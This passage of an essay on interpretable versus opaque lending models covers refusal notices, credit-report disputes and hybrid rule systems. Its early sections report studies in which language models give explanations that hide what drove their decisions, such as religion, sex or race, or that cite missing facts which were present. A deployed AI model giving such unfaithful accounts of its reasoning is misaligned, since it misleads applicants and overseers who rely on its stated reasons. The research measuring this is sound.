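If a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no separate score or rule to compare with its reasons. A loan file usually contains points for and against approval, so a model can write a sensible justification for either result. That justification may also leave out something that influenced the decision. If the model decides without first writing out its reasoning, there is even less to check.

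Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are true by changing only one detail and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the detail. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues into prompts containing multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, described the influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

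*Lie to Me* (2026) used similar tests on newer reasoning models and found rates from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depended heavily on the scoring method. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent. A two-stage automated procedure reversed their order, giving OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 71.9 percent and DeepSeek-R1 94.8 percent.

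Experiments that plant hints in quiz questions give only indirect evidence about lending. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions on 2,500 invented loan applications, along with job and university applications. Their program had a language model suggest details that might influence decisions. It then produced two versions of each application that differed in one such detail, and compared the decisions. It flagged a detail if approval rates differed significantly and the model making the decisions cited that detail as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

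Two loan applications differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the debt-to-income ratio was too serious a problem, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

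Other models had unstated preferences too. Five of the seven models favored women in loan decisions by roughly 1.5 to 3 points, and two favored formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the others, sometimes to call them irrelevant. The program counted these dismissals as mentions, so Grok's shorter list of unstated preferences does not show that its explanations were more honest.

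In a controlled test, the researchers instructed a model to use particular biases. The program detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model kept out of its reasoning and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. But another language model wrote the altered applications and may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. The program also can't find an influence that nobody thought to test, and all seven models date from 2025.

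These effects are large enough to matter to a bank that handles thousands of applications, but they do not show that most of the stated reasons were false, because a shift of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged. The experiment is good at finding discrimination across many cases but much weaker at proving that religion changed a particular decision, since a language model may give different answers to the same application.

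*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations help people or other models predict a model's behavior when details of a case are changed. In one failure it describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited occupation as the main factor. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, Claude reversed its prediction. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both details changed at once, so the example does not establish which one mattered.

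If a model rejects an applicant for lacking something, the applicant will naturally try to supply it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether supplying what was missing changes the decision, using small open models that chose among encyclopedia entries. When a model rejected an entry for lacking a date of death, for example, he added a sentence giving one and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the entry already contained the fact that the model called missing. Current commercial models may do better, but an employer could run the same check on real applications before telling candidates what they lacked.

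### What a creditor would have to prove

To prove that a notice under Regulation B is accurate, a creditor would have to show that it ran the same version of the model on the same record as in the original decision. It would also have to show that each factor it named lowered the score against a stated comparison, that no factor it omitted mattered more, and that the wording on the notice correctly describes the model's inputs. A clerk using the scorecard could show all of this by subtraction.

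With an opaque model, whether a stated reason counts as accurate can depend on which test the creditor chooses. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests can be adapted to lending. When a notice names only card use, one test replaces the applicant's card use with an approved person's and checks whether she now passes. The other keeps her card use, replaces everything else, and checks whether she still fails. The table applies both tests to models that start from a score of 205, deduct 40 points for high card use and a short credit history, and set the pass mark at 200.

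| How the model deducts points | Replace only card use | Keep only card use |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points if she has both | 205, so the notice passes the test | 205, so the notice fails the test |
| 40 points if she has either or both | 165, so the notice fails the test | 165, so the notice passes the test |

The first test is whether correcting card use would have reversed the refusal, and the second is whether card use alone was enough to cause it. Someone contesting a refusal needs the first answer most, but Regulation B does not specify which one makes a reason accurate. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must be based on the notice's purpose rather than on a search for a single correct measure.

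A creditor could also choose a test that its own method is certain to pass. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure selects exactly the factors that score highest on one measure of faithfulness. A bank that used that measure to check notices produced by the procedure would always get the best possible result, which would confirm only that it had done the calculation correctly.

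Some standard measures fail to detect damaged explanations. Selbæk and Hammer scrambled explanations and tested whether six measures detected the damage. Infidelity, which compares the changes an explanation predicts with the changes in the model's output, failed the test. Measures that reward short or concentrated explanations rated the damaged versions higher.

None of these tests would validate a complete refusal notice. Neither would the FinRegLab and Stanford tests, which could not confirm that the tools had found the most important inputs. Earnest promised Massachusetts that it can validate every reason on every notice. That promise is therefore much harder to keep with an opaque model than with a scorecard.

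A creditor that keeps its opaque model and the applicant's record can still prove narrower statements about the decision. For example, it can prove that she would have passed with a card balance of $500, or what each factor's exact Shapley value was relative to one specified baseline. If the model is a language model whose answers vary, the creditor would have to run each test many times and report how often the result changed.

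## Whether stated reasons help people overturn wrong decisions

For a true reason to help overturn a wrong credit refusal, the applicant has to read the notice, understand it, compare it with a fact she can check, file a challenge, and reach someone with the authority to change the result. Researchers have measured several of these steps, but on different groups of people. None of those studies followed refused applicants from the notice to a new decision by the lender, so they can't show what share of wrong refusals people overturn because of a stated reason.

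### From the notice to the record behind it

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tested financial disclosures on consumers and found that small changes in wording can make a disclosure much easier to understand, but that some content is hard to convey even in plain language. The testing did not cover refusal notices, so it doesn't show how many applicants understand the reasons they are given.

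Most borrowers can probably understand a reason such as "length of residence", but an account of how a model weighed its factors is harder to understand. Huang and Grote cite an argument by Grote and Paulo (2025) that laypeople can't be assumed to have the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret such explanations correctly.

An applicant who understands the reason may still not have the record it was based on. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail, including "explanation without evidence". It argues that research and regulation concentrate on giving people reasons, but that people also need access to evidence, somewhere to take the challenge, clear standards and an effective remedy. In the loan example, the notice naming credit use was the explanation and the balance on file was the evidence.

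Refused borrowers in the US can usually get that evidence from a free credit report. Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* (2024) describes a survey of more than 4,000 volunteers who tried to check their credit reports. Among those who succeeded, 44 percent found at least one error. The full report, *Credit Checkup* (2024), adds that 11 percent of them found their credit reports somewhat or extremely hard to get. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and people who suspect a mistake may be more likely to sign up.

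### What happened when people disputed their credit reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, published a more careful study in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). The FTC invited a random sample of people with credit histories, and 1,001 took part. Each participant reviewed reports from up to three national credit bureaus with a trained helper, for a total of 2,968 reports. The researchers encouraged participants to use the ordinary legal process to dispute any error that could affect a credit score. FICO calculated the score each disputed report would get if the participant was right about every error, and rescored the report if the bureau accepted only some of the claims.

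| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Got a different credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

Credit bureaus resolved every disputed item for 37 percent of the people who filed a dispute, changed some items for 42 percent, and changed nothing for 21 percent. About one in five people who filed reached a better credit tier, which might get them a lower interest rate. For more than half of those whose scores changed, the largest change was under 20 points.

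The outcome of a dispute doesn't prove whether the report was wrong. A bureau must delete an item it can't verify, even if the item is accurate, and it can also reject a valid claim. If the bureaus had accepted every claim, 363 reports would have had new scores instead of 211. The Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* compares the FTC's results with a 2011 study that the credit reporting industry commissioned from the research group PERC. The FTC found that 2.2 percent of reports had an error serious enough to change the price of a loan, while PERC found that fewer than 1 percent led to a correction that changed the score by 25 points or more.

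Only 3.9 percent of the people the FTC invited took part in its study. The agency compared them with those who didn't and expected any bias to be modest. The help participants received in checking their credit reports matters more here, since most people check theirs alone or not at all. The Utah comparison also cites a 2012 CFPB estimate that between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of consumers with active credit had disputed an item, far below the 26 percent in the FTC study.

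The participants found these errors by reading their whole files, without any stated reason for a refusal. A person refused by an opaque model can do the same. The study is good evidence for letting people see their records, but it doesn't show that reasons add anything. With a stated reason, an applicant could save time by checking one entry out of dozens, and she could learn that the entry mattered. Researchers could test this by giving some refused applicants a fuller notice than others and counting how many in each group got the decision reversed.

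The FTC later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up the dispute. Corrections tended to last. The FTC found only two cases in which negative information reappeared after a bureau removed it, about 1 percent of the people whose reports had changed.

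### Complaints since 2024

More recent figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies concerned. It received 6.6 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 total, and 88 percent were about credit or consumer reporting, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers January 2024 to June 2025. About 52 percent of the complaints that the agency sent to the three national bureaus in that period came from people who reported inaccurate information and said they had already tried to get the bureau to fix it. By the end of the period, each bureau was taking more than 50 days on average to reply. The CFPB also found near-identical replies that the bureaus had used more than 1,000 times.

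These complaints now succeed less often. ProPublica reported that Experian gave relief, which usually means changing the person's report, in 20 percent of cases in 2024 and in less than 1 percent in 2025. The CFPB told ProPublica that bots and credit repair firms had flooded the system, and some of those firms dispute accurate entries. This could partly explain a low success rate, but it less convincingly explains so steep a fall in one year, especially as ProPublica found a sharp drop at only two of the three bureaus.

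Complaints to the CFPB are also a poor guide to how disputes usually end, because most disputes go through the credit bureaus' own systems, and the bureaus don't publish how many people those systems help. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reported that the CFPB changed its portal in June 2026, partly to remind people to use the bureaus' systems first. Even a plain mistake can take a long time to remove. ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant who spent nearly a year getting a $240,000 debt she didn't owe removed from her credit report.

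In the earlier example of 10,000 loan applicants, the readable model wrongly refused 50 more people than the opaque one. It would leave fewer people wrongly refused in the end only if more than half of the 100 people refused over file errors got their refusals reversed. That rate looks optimistic given the dispute figures. Refused applicants have a stronger motive to check their files than the FTC's participants had, but a lender doesn't have to reopen an application when a report is corrected.

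### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

Someone also has to recognize that the decision was wrong, and seeing how a model works does not always help with that. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that multiplied each factor by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its output. The formula had either two factors or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

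The people who saw the two-factor formula were the best at anticipating the model's predictions, but they were no more likely than the others to follow the model when it was right. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the formula, including the $350,000, corrected that estimate less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with prices closer to the US average had the same result.

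The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

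The participants in these experiments were pricing strangers' apartments, not contesting a decision about themselves. An applicant who reads that her card balance is $9,000 when she paid it off in March can spot the error without evaluating a formula. The experiments are more relevant to the employee who hears her challenge, who may have the model's workings on the screen but no personal knowledge of the case. They suggest that the lender should flag anything unusual in the file and have that employee form a view before seeing the score.

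The 2026 papers on contestability do not test whether stated reasons help people overturn wrong decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on definitions and proofs, and Huang and Grote rely on philosophical argument. A more direct test would give people real or realistic decisions about themselves, some of them wrong, and measure how often each kind of explanation led to a successful challenge.

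### Which errors a stated reason exposes

Factual errors are the easiest to find. Freiesleben and colleagues give examples such as duplicate entries in a credit history, an out-of-date employment status, and court records that belong to someone with the same name. A loan applicant knows the truth about these better than the lender does, and often has a document to prove it.

A stated reason can also reveal a forbidden factor. If a notice gives marital status as the reason for refusing a loan, the applicant can show that the lender broke the law without access to the model. Few lenders would write that, though. If a model discriminates through a permitted factor, such as the applicant's college, her own notice won't reveal the discrimination.

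Sometimes a stated reason is accurate and lawful but doesn't mean in this case what it usually means. Suppose a lender refuses a doctor because she has been in her job for only two months. Short employment may predict default in general, but she has just finished her training and taken a permanent post. Once she knows the reason, she can explain this. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people submit such evidence because they think a decision should rest on everything relevant. They acknowledge that the lender usually has no model that takes the new fact into account. The doctor would have to persuade an employee that it changes her risk enough to matter.

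A stated reason helps much less to expose a mistake when the fact it cites is true but badly weighted than when the fact is false. Suppose a loan applicant scores 190 when the pass mark is 200, and the scorecard gives her 30 points for using 60 percent of her available credit. If the repayment records of similar borrowers would justify 45 points, she should have scored 205 and received the loan. Her rejection notice accurately lists credit use as a reason. She checks the balance, finds that it is correct, and has nothing to dispute. To discover the mistake, she would need the repayment records of thousands of other borrowers, which the lender has and she doesn't. A regulator or outside expert with those records could find it, more easily in a scorecard than in a neural network.

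### True reasons that leave nothing to change

An applicant who accepts that the refusal was correct may want to know how to qualify next time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, showed that even a simple, fully visible model can leave her with no way to do so. Their method searches for the easiest set of changes that would get a particular person approved:

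minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is her record, a is a set of changes to it, and f is the model, which outputs +1 for approval. A(x) contains only changes she could make. For example, she can pay off debt or gain a degree, but she can't get younger or lose a degree. If no set of changes satisfies both conditions, the method proves that nothing she could change would get her approved by that model.

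The researchers applied this to records of 30,000 credit card holders, using logistic regression models with at most 16 factors. Some of the models left people with no way to get approved because they included a factor recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A notice naming that factor would be accurate and specific, but it would not help someone who really had defaulted. The lender could help that person only by changing the model, for example by counting recent defaults instead. Someone whose record wrongly included another person's default could use the same notice to find the mistake.

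When Ustun and colleagues simplified the model by strengthening a penalty that removes factors, its error rate barely changed, but more people lost every route to approval because the penalty had removed factors they could change. Among those who still had a route, the median person had to move at least one factor relative to other people by an amount that rose from 20 to 39 percentiles as the penalty grew. Ustun and colleagues warn against reading this as a general rule, but a lender that shortens its model to make it readable should check which factors it drops.

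A list of possible changes can also reveal a questionable weight in the model that a stated reason alone would hide. On another credit dataset, the changes listed for a 28-year-old included having one more payment 60 to 89 days late. No sensible lender would want an applicant to pay late more often, and the weight probably arose because the model included several closely related counts of late payments. The applicant could reasonably question the model, but the error would not prove that her refusal was wrong.

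### Whether reasons make lenders more careful

Having to give reasons might prevent wrong decisions even if no applicant ever used the reasons to contest one. According to a 2022 CFPB circular, Congress expected that making lenders send notices of their reasons would discourage discrimination, but the circular contains no data on whether lenders discriminated less once they had to send them.

There is better evidence that reading a model helps its builders. Reading a model exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, and auditing one exposed the factor that left people without a route to approval. Both findings came from access to the model itself, which a refusal notice doesn't provide.

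Someone who compares a lender's notices with its records can hold the lender to account after the fact, as the Massachusetts attorney general did with Earnest. ProPublica reports that the credit bureaus granted relief more often while the CFPB was pressing them to fix errors than after the agency's new leadership halted most of its work in 2025. The bureaus' legal duty to investigate disputes did not change, which suggests that relief depends heavily on outside pressure.

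## Whether the restriction stays affordable as opaque models improve

Opaque models are likely to keep getting more accurate, and a rule that allows only interpretable models will then lead to more wrong decisions that an opaque model would have avoided. People can offset some of these errors by getting wrong refusals reversed. Whether the restriction remains acceptable depends on how many refusals they get reversed and how fast the accuracy gap grows.

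### A break-even account

The numbers in this example are invented. An opaque model wrongly refuses 10,000 loan applicants. Ten percent of them challenge the refusal, and a tenth of those challenges succeed, which leaves 9,900 people wrongly refused. With an interpretable model, 10 percent also challenge, but 60 percent of the challenges succeed because people can see what to dispute. The interpretable model leaves fewer people wrongly refused if:

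R × (1 − c × r) < Q × (1 − c × q)

The readable model wrongly refuses R people and the opaque model wrongly refuses Q. A share c of those people challenge the refusal, and their challenges succeed at rate r against the readable model and q against the opaque one.

| Model | Wrongly refused | Share who challenge | Challenges that succeed | Still wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 9,900 |
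| Interpretable, at break-even | 10,532 | 10% | 60% | 9,900 |
| Opaque | 10,000 | 30% | 10% | 9,700 |
| Interpretable, at break-even | 11,829 | 30% | 60% | 9,700 |
| Opaque, after improvement | 8,000 | 10% | 10% | 7,920 |
| Interpretable | 10,500 | 10% | 60% | 9,870 |

If 10 percent of wrongly refused people challenge, the interpretable model can make about 532 more wrong refusals than the opaque model before it leaves more people wrongly refused after challenges. If 30 percent challenge, the limit rises to about 1,829. If the opaque model improves until it wrongly refuses only 8,000 people, while the interpretable model still wrongly refuses 10,500, the interpretable model leaves 1,950 more people wrongly refused at a 10 percent challenge rate. About 45 percent would have to challenge for the two models to leave the same number wrongly refused.

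These limits depend heavily on the gap between the two success rates, which nobody has measured. An applicant refused by an opaque model can still get her credit report and prove an entry wrong. If 40 percent of challenges to the opaque model's decisions succeeded instead of 10 percent, the limit of 532 would fall to about 213.

The limit of 1,829 is probably too high for another reason. It assumes that people overturn 18 percent of the interpretable model's wrong refusals, but most of those refusals may be chance errors in prediction, made from files in which every fact is correct. If only an eighth came from errors in the file, and people could overturn only those, the limit would be at most about 1,086.

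The account also leaves out differences in harm between wrong refusals. Being refused a mortgage can mean losing a home, which is worse than missing a store card discount. The extra people whom the interpretable model refuses may differ from those who win their challenges. They may have unusual records that a simple model misjudges, or lack the time to dispute the refusal.

Counting one correction per successful challenge undervalues challenges that expose a systematic fault. If an applicant shows that the lender's software counts the balance of every joint account twice, the lender can correct the same error for every other refused applicant with a joint account, and those corrections could outweigh the 532 extra errors.

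If the interpretable model is less accurate, it may approve more people who then default. These wrongly granted loans count against it, since the borrowers can end up with debt and a damaged credit record, and they had no reason to challenge an approval. The account also gives no value to reasons owed for their own sake, which could justify an interpretable model somewhat above the break-even point.

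### Why the cost could keep rising

On public credit data, the best interpretable models still trail the best opaque ones by less than 0.01 in AUC, but the gap has probably grown on other tabular datasets. Richer data could widen it in lending too. For example, two years of bank transactions could make the best prediction function much more complex without giving the lender and the regulator anything new to disagree about. Blattner and colleagues favor auditing a complex model over requiring a simple one under those conditions. If the regulator in their analysis also valued an applicant's ability to contest a refusal, the restriction would remain worthwhile at somewhat higher complexity.

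Competition could make the restriction expensive for a lender that adopts it alone. Suppose two lenders receive the same applications, and only one uses a more accurate opaque model. That lender rejects some future defaulters whom its rival's readable model approves. These applicants can borrow only from the rival, which ends up with more than its share of defaulters. The rival may have to raise its interest rates, and its best customers may then leave. A rule that binds every lender would prevent this, unless borrowers can go to lenders outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

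Some useful factors may also be too subtle for people to assess. In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) predicted the activity of a cancer-related gene in breast tumors from 17,322 other genes. Their method gives each patient her own linear formula, and the typical formula used 94 genes. When the researchers kept only the genes that survived repeated refitting, 15 remained. A patient can read a list of 15 genes but cannot judge whether it makes sense. A lender might likewise find that the timing of hundreds of small payments predicts default. The applicant could check that the payments happened, but not whether the pattern deserves the weight the model gives it.

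### Predictive traits that lenders may not use

Lawmakers already accept less accurate predictions for the sake of other values. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of Regulation B, a creditor may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, even if the trait predicts default. It may consider age only in a statistically sound scoring system that treats people aged 62 or older at least as well as younger ones. It may not consider whether an applicant has a telephone listing, although it may consider whether there is a telephone in her home.

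The EU went further in insurance. A 2004 directive let member states allow different premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to *CJEU* (2011), a case summary from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Court of Justice struck down that exemption with effect from December 21, 2012, so insurers had to stop using sex to set premiums even where the data supported it.

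The precedent would be stronger if such bans reduced accuracy substantially. *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (Andreeva and Matuszyk, 2019) examined car loans that a European bank made from 2003 to 2009. About 1.3 percent of the women and 1.8 percent of the men missed two monthly payments in a row. Sex was a statistically significant predictor of missing these payments, but removing it from the model left accuracy virtually unchanged, because other factors in the file carried much of the same information. Accuracy fell significantly only when the researchers also removed the factors associated with sex.

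US lenders may generally keep those other factors. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that from July 21, 2026, the regulation expressly excludes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. Lenders still may not design a neutral factor as a proxy to favor or disadvantage a protected group. But a ban that leaves most proxies in place lowers accuracy only slightly.

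A ban on using a trait may also reduce accuracy less as models improve, because a better model can infer more of the missing information from the rest of the file. A ban on opaque models would probably reduce accuracy more over time, because it would rule out those better models. The bans on traits therefore show that lawmakers will put another value ahead of accuracy, but not that they would accept a loss of accuracy that keeps growing.

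The costs are easier to see with annuities, which turn savings into an income for life. Women cost insurers more because they live longer on average. *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) modeled a ban on pricing by sex in the UK, where people with certain pension savings had to buy an annuity. In most of the cases modeled, men lost the equivalent of at least 3 percent of their retirement wealth. Most of this was a transfer to women, and the overall efficiency loss was small. Insurers could reduce the transfer by up to half, compared with fixed contracts, by changing the contracts they offered.

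The efficiency loss was small partly because nobody could leave the market. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that it could be substantial where buying is voluntary. Borrowing usually is voluntary, so if an interpretable model's errors made loans more expensive for safe borrowers, some of them would stop borrowing.

These bans may also be a mistake, and so a poor precedent. In the car loan data, women were better credit risks than men, and their acceptance rate relative to men's was higher when the model included sex. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) argues that lenders should responsibly collect data on protected traits and use it in building their models, since this may reduce discrimination and raise profits.

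### Limits on what any model can predict

If chance decides part of the outcome, it limits how accurate any model can be, and therefore how much more accurate an opaque model can be than an interpretable one. Suppose that, among borrowers with identical files, 80 percent repay and 20 percent default. The most accurate prediction is that they will all repay, which is wrong for one in five. If an interpretable model already predicts this, no opaque model using the same files can be more accurate on these borrowers.

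This ceiling depends on the data. If a lender adds bank transactions to the file, it may discover that some of the 20 percent had stopped receiving wages, which raises the ceiling. An interpretable model can use the same fact if somebody turns it into a named factor, such as "no wages for two months". The restriction makes decisions much less accurate only if the new data helps in ways that nobody can turn into such factors.

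### AI that helps to write readable rules

Better AI can also improve the interpretable models. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system called CLIPPER in which a language model writes short rules as computer code. In each round, the language model sees up to 100 past cases with their outcomes and proposes one rule. The system tests the rule on all the training cases, gives it a weight if it is good enough, and draws the next sample mostly from cases that the existing rules explain badly. A rule's weight is approximately:

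½ log(p / q)

Here p is the total weight of the cases that the rule correctly picks out, and q is the total weight of those it picks out wrongly. To score a new person, the system adds the weights of the rules that match her to a fixed starting value. It doesn't use the language model for this step. Rules that don't match her don't affect her score, so a lender could show her the whole calculation without showing her every rule.

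The researchers tested CLIPPER on eight tables, including COMPAS records and home equity credit lines. Given samples of 100 cases from 1,200, CLIPPER misclassified 22.5 percent of new cases, and SLIPPER, an older rule-finding program, misclassified 23.4 percent. CLIPPER's typical rule sets had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings. Learning one set cost about four cents.

The advantage was largest on small datasets. At eight of nine dataset sizes, CLIPPER with statistical hints from SLIPPER's search beat a version of SLIPPER that used all the training cases. It lost at the largest size, 2,000 cases, and large lenders have far more records than that. The researchers also compared CLIPPER only with other interpretable methods, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy gap with opaque models it could close.

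CLIPPER did much better on text, which is harder to turn into factors that people can check. After training on 750 messages or reviews, it misclassified 16.4 percent of new ones, compared with 26.0 percent for SLIPPER. Both used only rules about which words appeared. In principle, a lender could apply such rules to an employer's letter and quote the words that counted against an applicant.

Part of CLIPPER's success seems to come from the language model's background knowledge. When the researchers replaced the names of factors and categories with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error rate on the eight tables rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. That knowledge could include stereotypes as well as facts, so somebody would still have to read the rules before using them, though there are few enough to make this practical.

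Some developers are designing interpretable models for AI agents rather than people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes automating this design and argues that agents now do more of the analysis and may struggle with charts made for people. A model that only an agent could follow would not give an applicant legible grounds unless she had an agent she trusted to check it for her.

### Designs that use both kinds of model

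A lender can use an opaque model to find factors and a readable rule to make the decision. An additive model with 23 factors, for example, has 253 pairs that might have a combined effect. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to choose among such pairs. CLIPPER goes further and has a language model write the rules.

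This design keeps the whole decision legible. The applicant may not learn why the opaque model suggested a factor, but she can calculate how correcting her card balance changes her score. The design works only if the final rule stays short. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier system, FeatLLM, that typically generated 200 rules for each possible outcome, too many for most applicants to follow.

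Another design trains a readable model to imitate an opaque one. A single simple model usually can't reproduce everything a complex model does, so Craig and colleagues fit a new linear formula for each person. They call the opaque model the teacher. For a person with record x\*, their method chooses the weights β that minimize:

Σ Sⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ·β)² + (μ / √n) (t\* − x\*·β)² + penalty

The first part measures how badly the formula fits the outcomes yⱼ of past cases with records xⱼ. Sⱼ gives more influence to cases for which the teacher's prediction is similar to its prediction for this person, t\*. The second part pulls the formula toward t\*. The pull is stronger when μ, which measures how much more accurate the teacher is than an ordinary linear model, is large and when n, the effective number of similar past cases, is small. The penalty discourages large weights and, in the version described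 here, removes weak factors.

On 17 public datasets, the formulas recovered a median of 94 percent of the teacher's improvement over a single linear model. The datasets were fairly small, with at most 4,177 cases, and every task was to predict a quantity, such as a car's fuel economy, rather than a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults.

Unlike LIME's formula, this one produces the prediction, so the contributions it lists are exact. The teacher's predictions determine which past cases count and also pull the result in a particular direction, but how the teacher arrived at them stays hidden in Craig's method. In the fuel economy example, the teacher's prediction for a typical car had about 17 percent as much weight as all 235 past cars combined.

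Two loan applicants could count as similar because the teacher predicts the same risk for both, even if one has a short credit history and the other has large debts. If either corrects her file, the teacher's prediction may change, and with it every weight in her formula, so she can't work out the effect herself. Eisenberg and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

A regulator could instead vary the restriction with the stakes. It might let a lender use any model to set a card limit but require a readable one for refusing a mortgage. Card customers would then get whatever reasons the lender could extract from the model. People probably challenge decisions more often when they have more to lose, so the break-even limit is likely to be higher for mortgages too.

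The value of contesting a decision depends on whether it can be reversed. A lender can approve a mortgage application a month late, but the house may have been sold by then. When nobody can undo a decision, winning a challenge afterward doesn't help the person harmed, so accuracy at the start matters more. A readable model can still help if someone checks its rules before using them.

### Which kidneys to offer out of turn

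Another option is to let readable rules decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person or an opaque model. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the placement of donated kidneys, which is urgent and hard to reverse. In 2023, nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US were never transplanted. The organizations that place them normally offer each kidney to compatible patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can skip the order to place a kidney faster, but that is unfair to the patients they pass over.

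The researchers trained models to predict whether a kidney would be accepted within its first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for missing the chance to speed up a hard-to-place kidney, and 0.5 for departing from the order unnecessarily. If p is the probability of early acceptance, keeping to the order has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and departing from it has an expected penalty of 0.5p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so it is best to keep to the order above that threshold and depart from it below. Anyone who thinks skipping patients is worse can raise the 0.5 penalty, and raising it to 1 would lower the threshold to 1/2.

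Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each estimated a range for p. A model gave a recommendation only if its whole range was on one side of 2/3. If only one model gave a recommendation, or both gave the same one, the system followed it. If the recommendations conflicted or neither model gave one, the system handed off the decision. A person could decide those cases in practice, but in the test they went to XGBoost, the opaque boosted-tree program.

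The readable rules decided 93.5 percent of the 21,574 test kidneys, and the system passed on the other 6.5 percent. The table compares this system with using XGBoost for every kidney.

| Who gave a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Accuracy, rules | Accuracy, XGBoost | Average cost, rules | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
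| Only the tree | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or in conflict | 6.5% | passed on | 0.704 | passed on | 0.202 |
| All kidneys, including those passed on | 100% | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.143 | 0.131 |

The system's average cost was 9.1 percent higher than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of the increase came from the 14.2 percent of kidneys on which only one readable model gave a recommendation. If the system had passed those on to XGBoost too, the increase would have been about 3 percent, but readable rules would have decided 79.4 percent of cases instead of 93.5 percent.

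XGBoost was also less accurate on those kidneys than on the ones that the system passed on. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the outcomes for those kidneys may depend more on chance, in which case a more complex model or more data would help little. That could explain why both approaches did badly on them, but XGBoost was still five to nine percentage points more accurate, so chance can't explain the whole gap.

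The lost accuracy could affect patients. Among 2,738 relatively good kidneys that had gone unused, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the rule-based system flagged 1,920, which is 159 fewer. Nobody knows how many of those 159 would have reached a patient, since a flag doesn't guarantee that anyone accepts the kidney.

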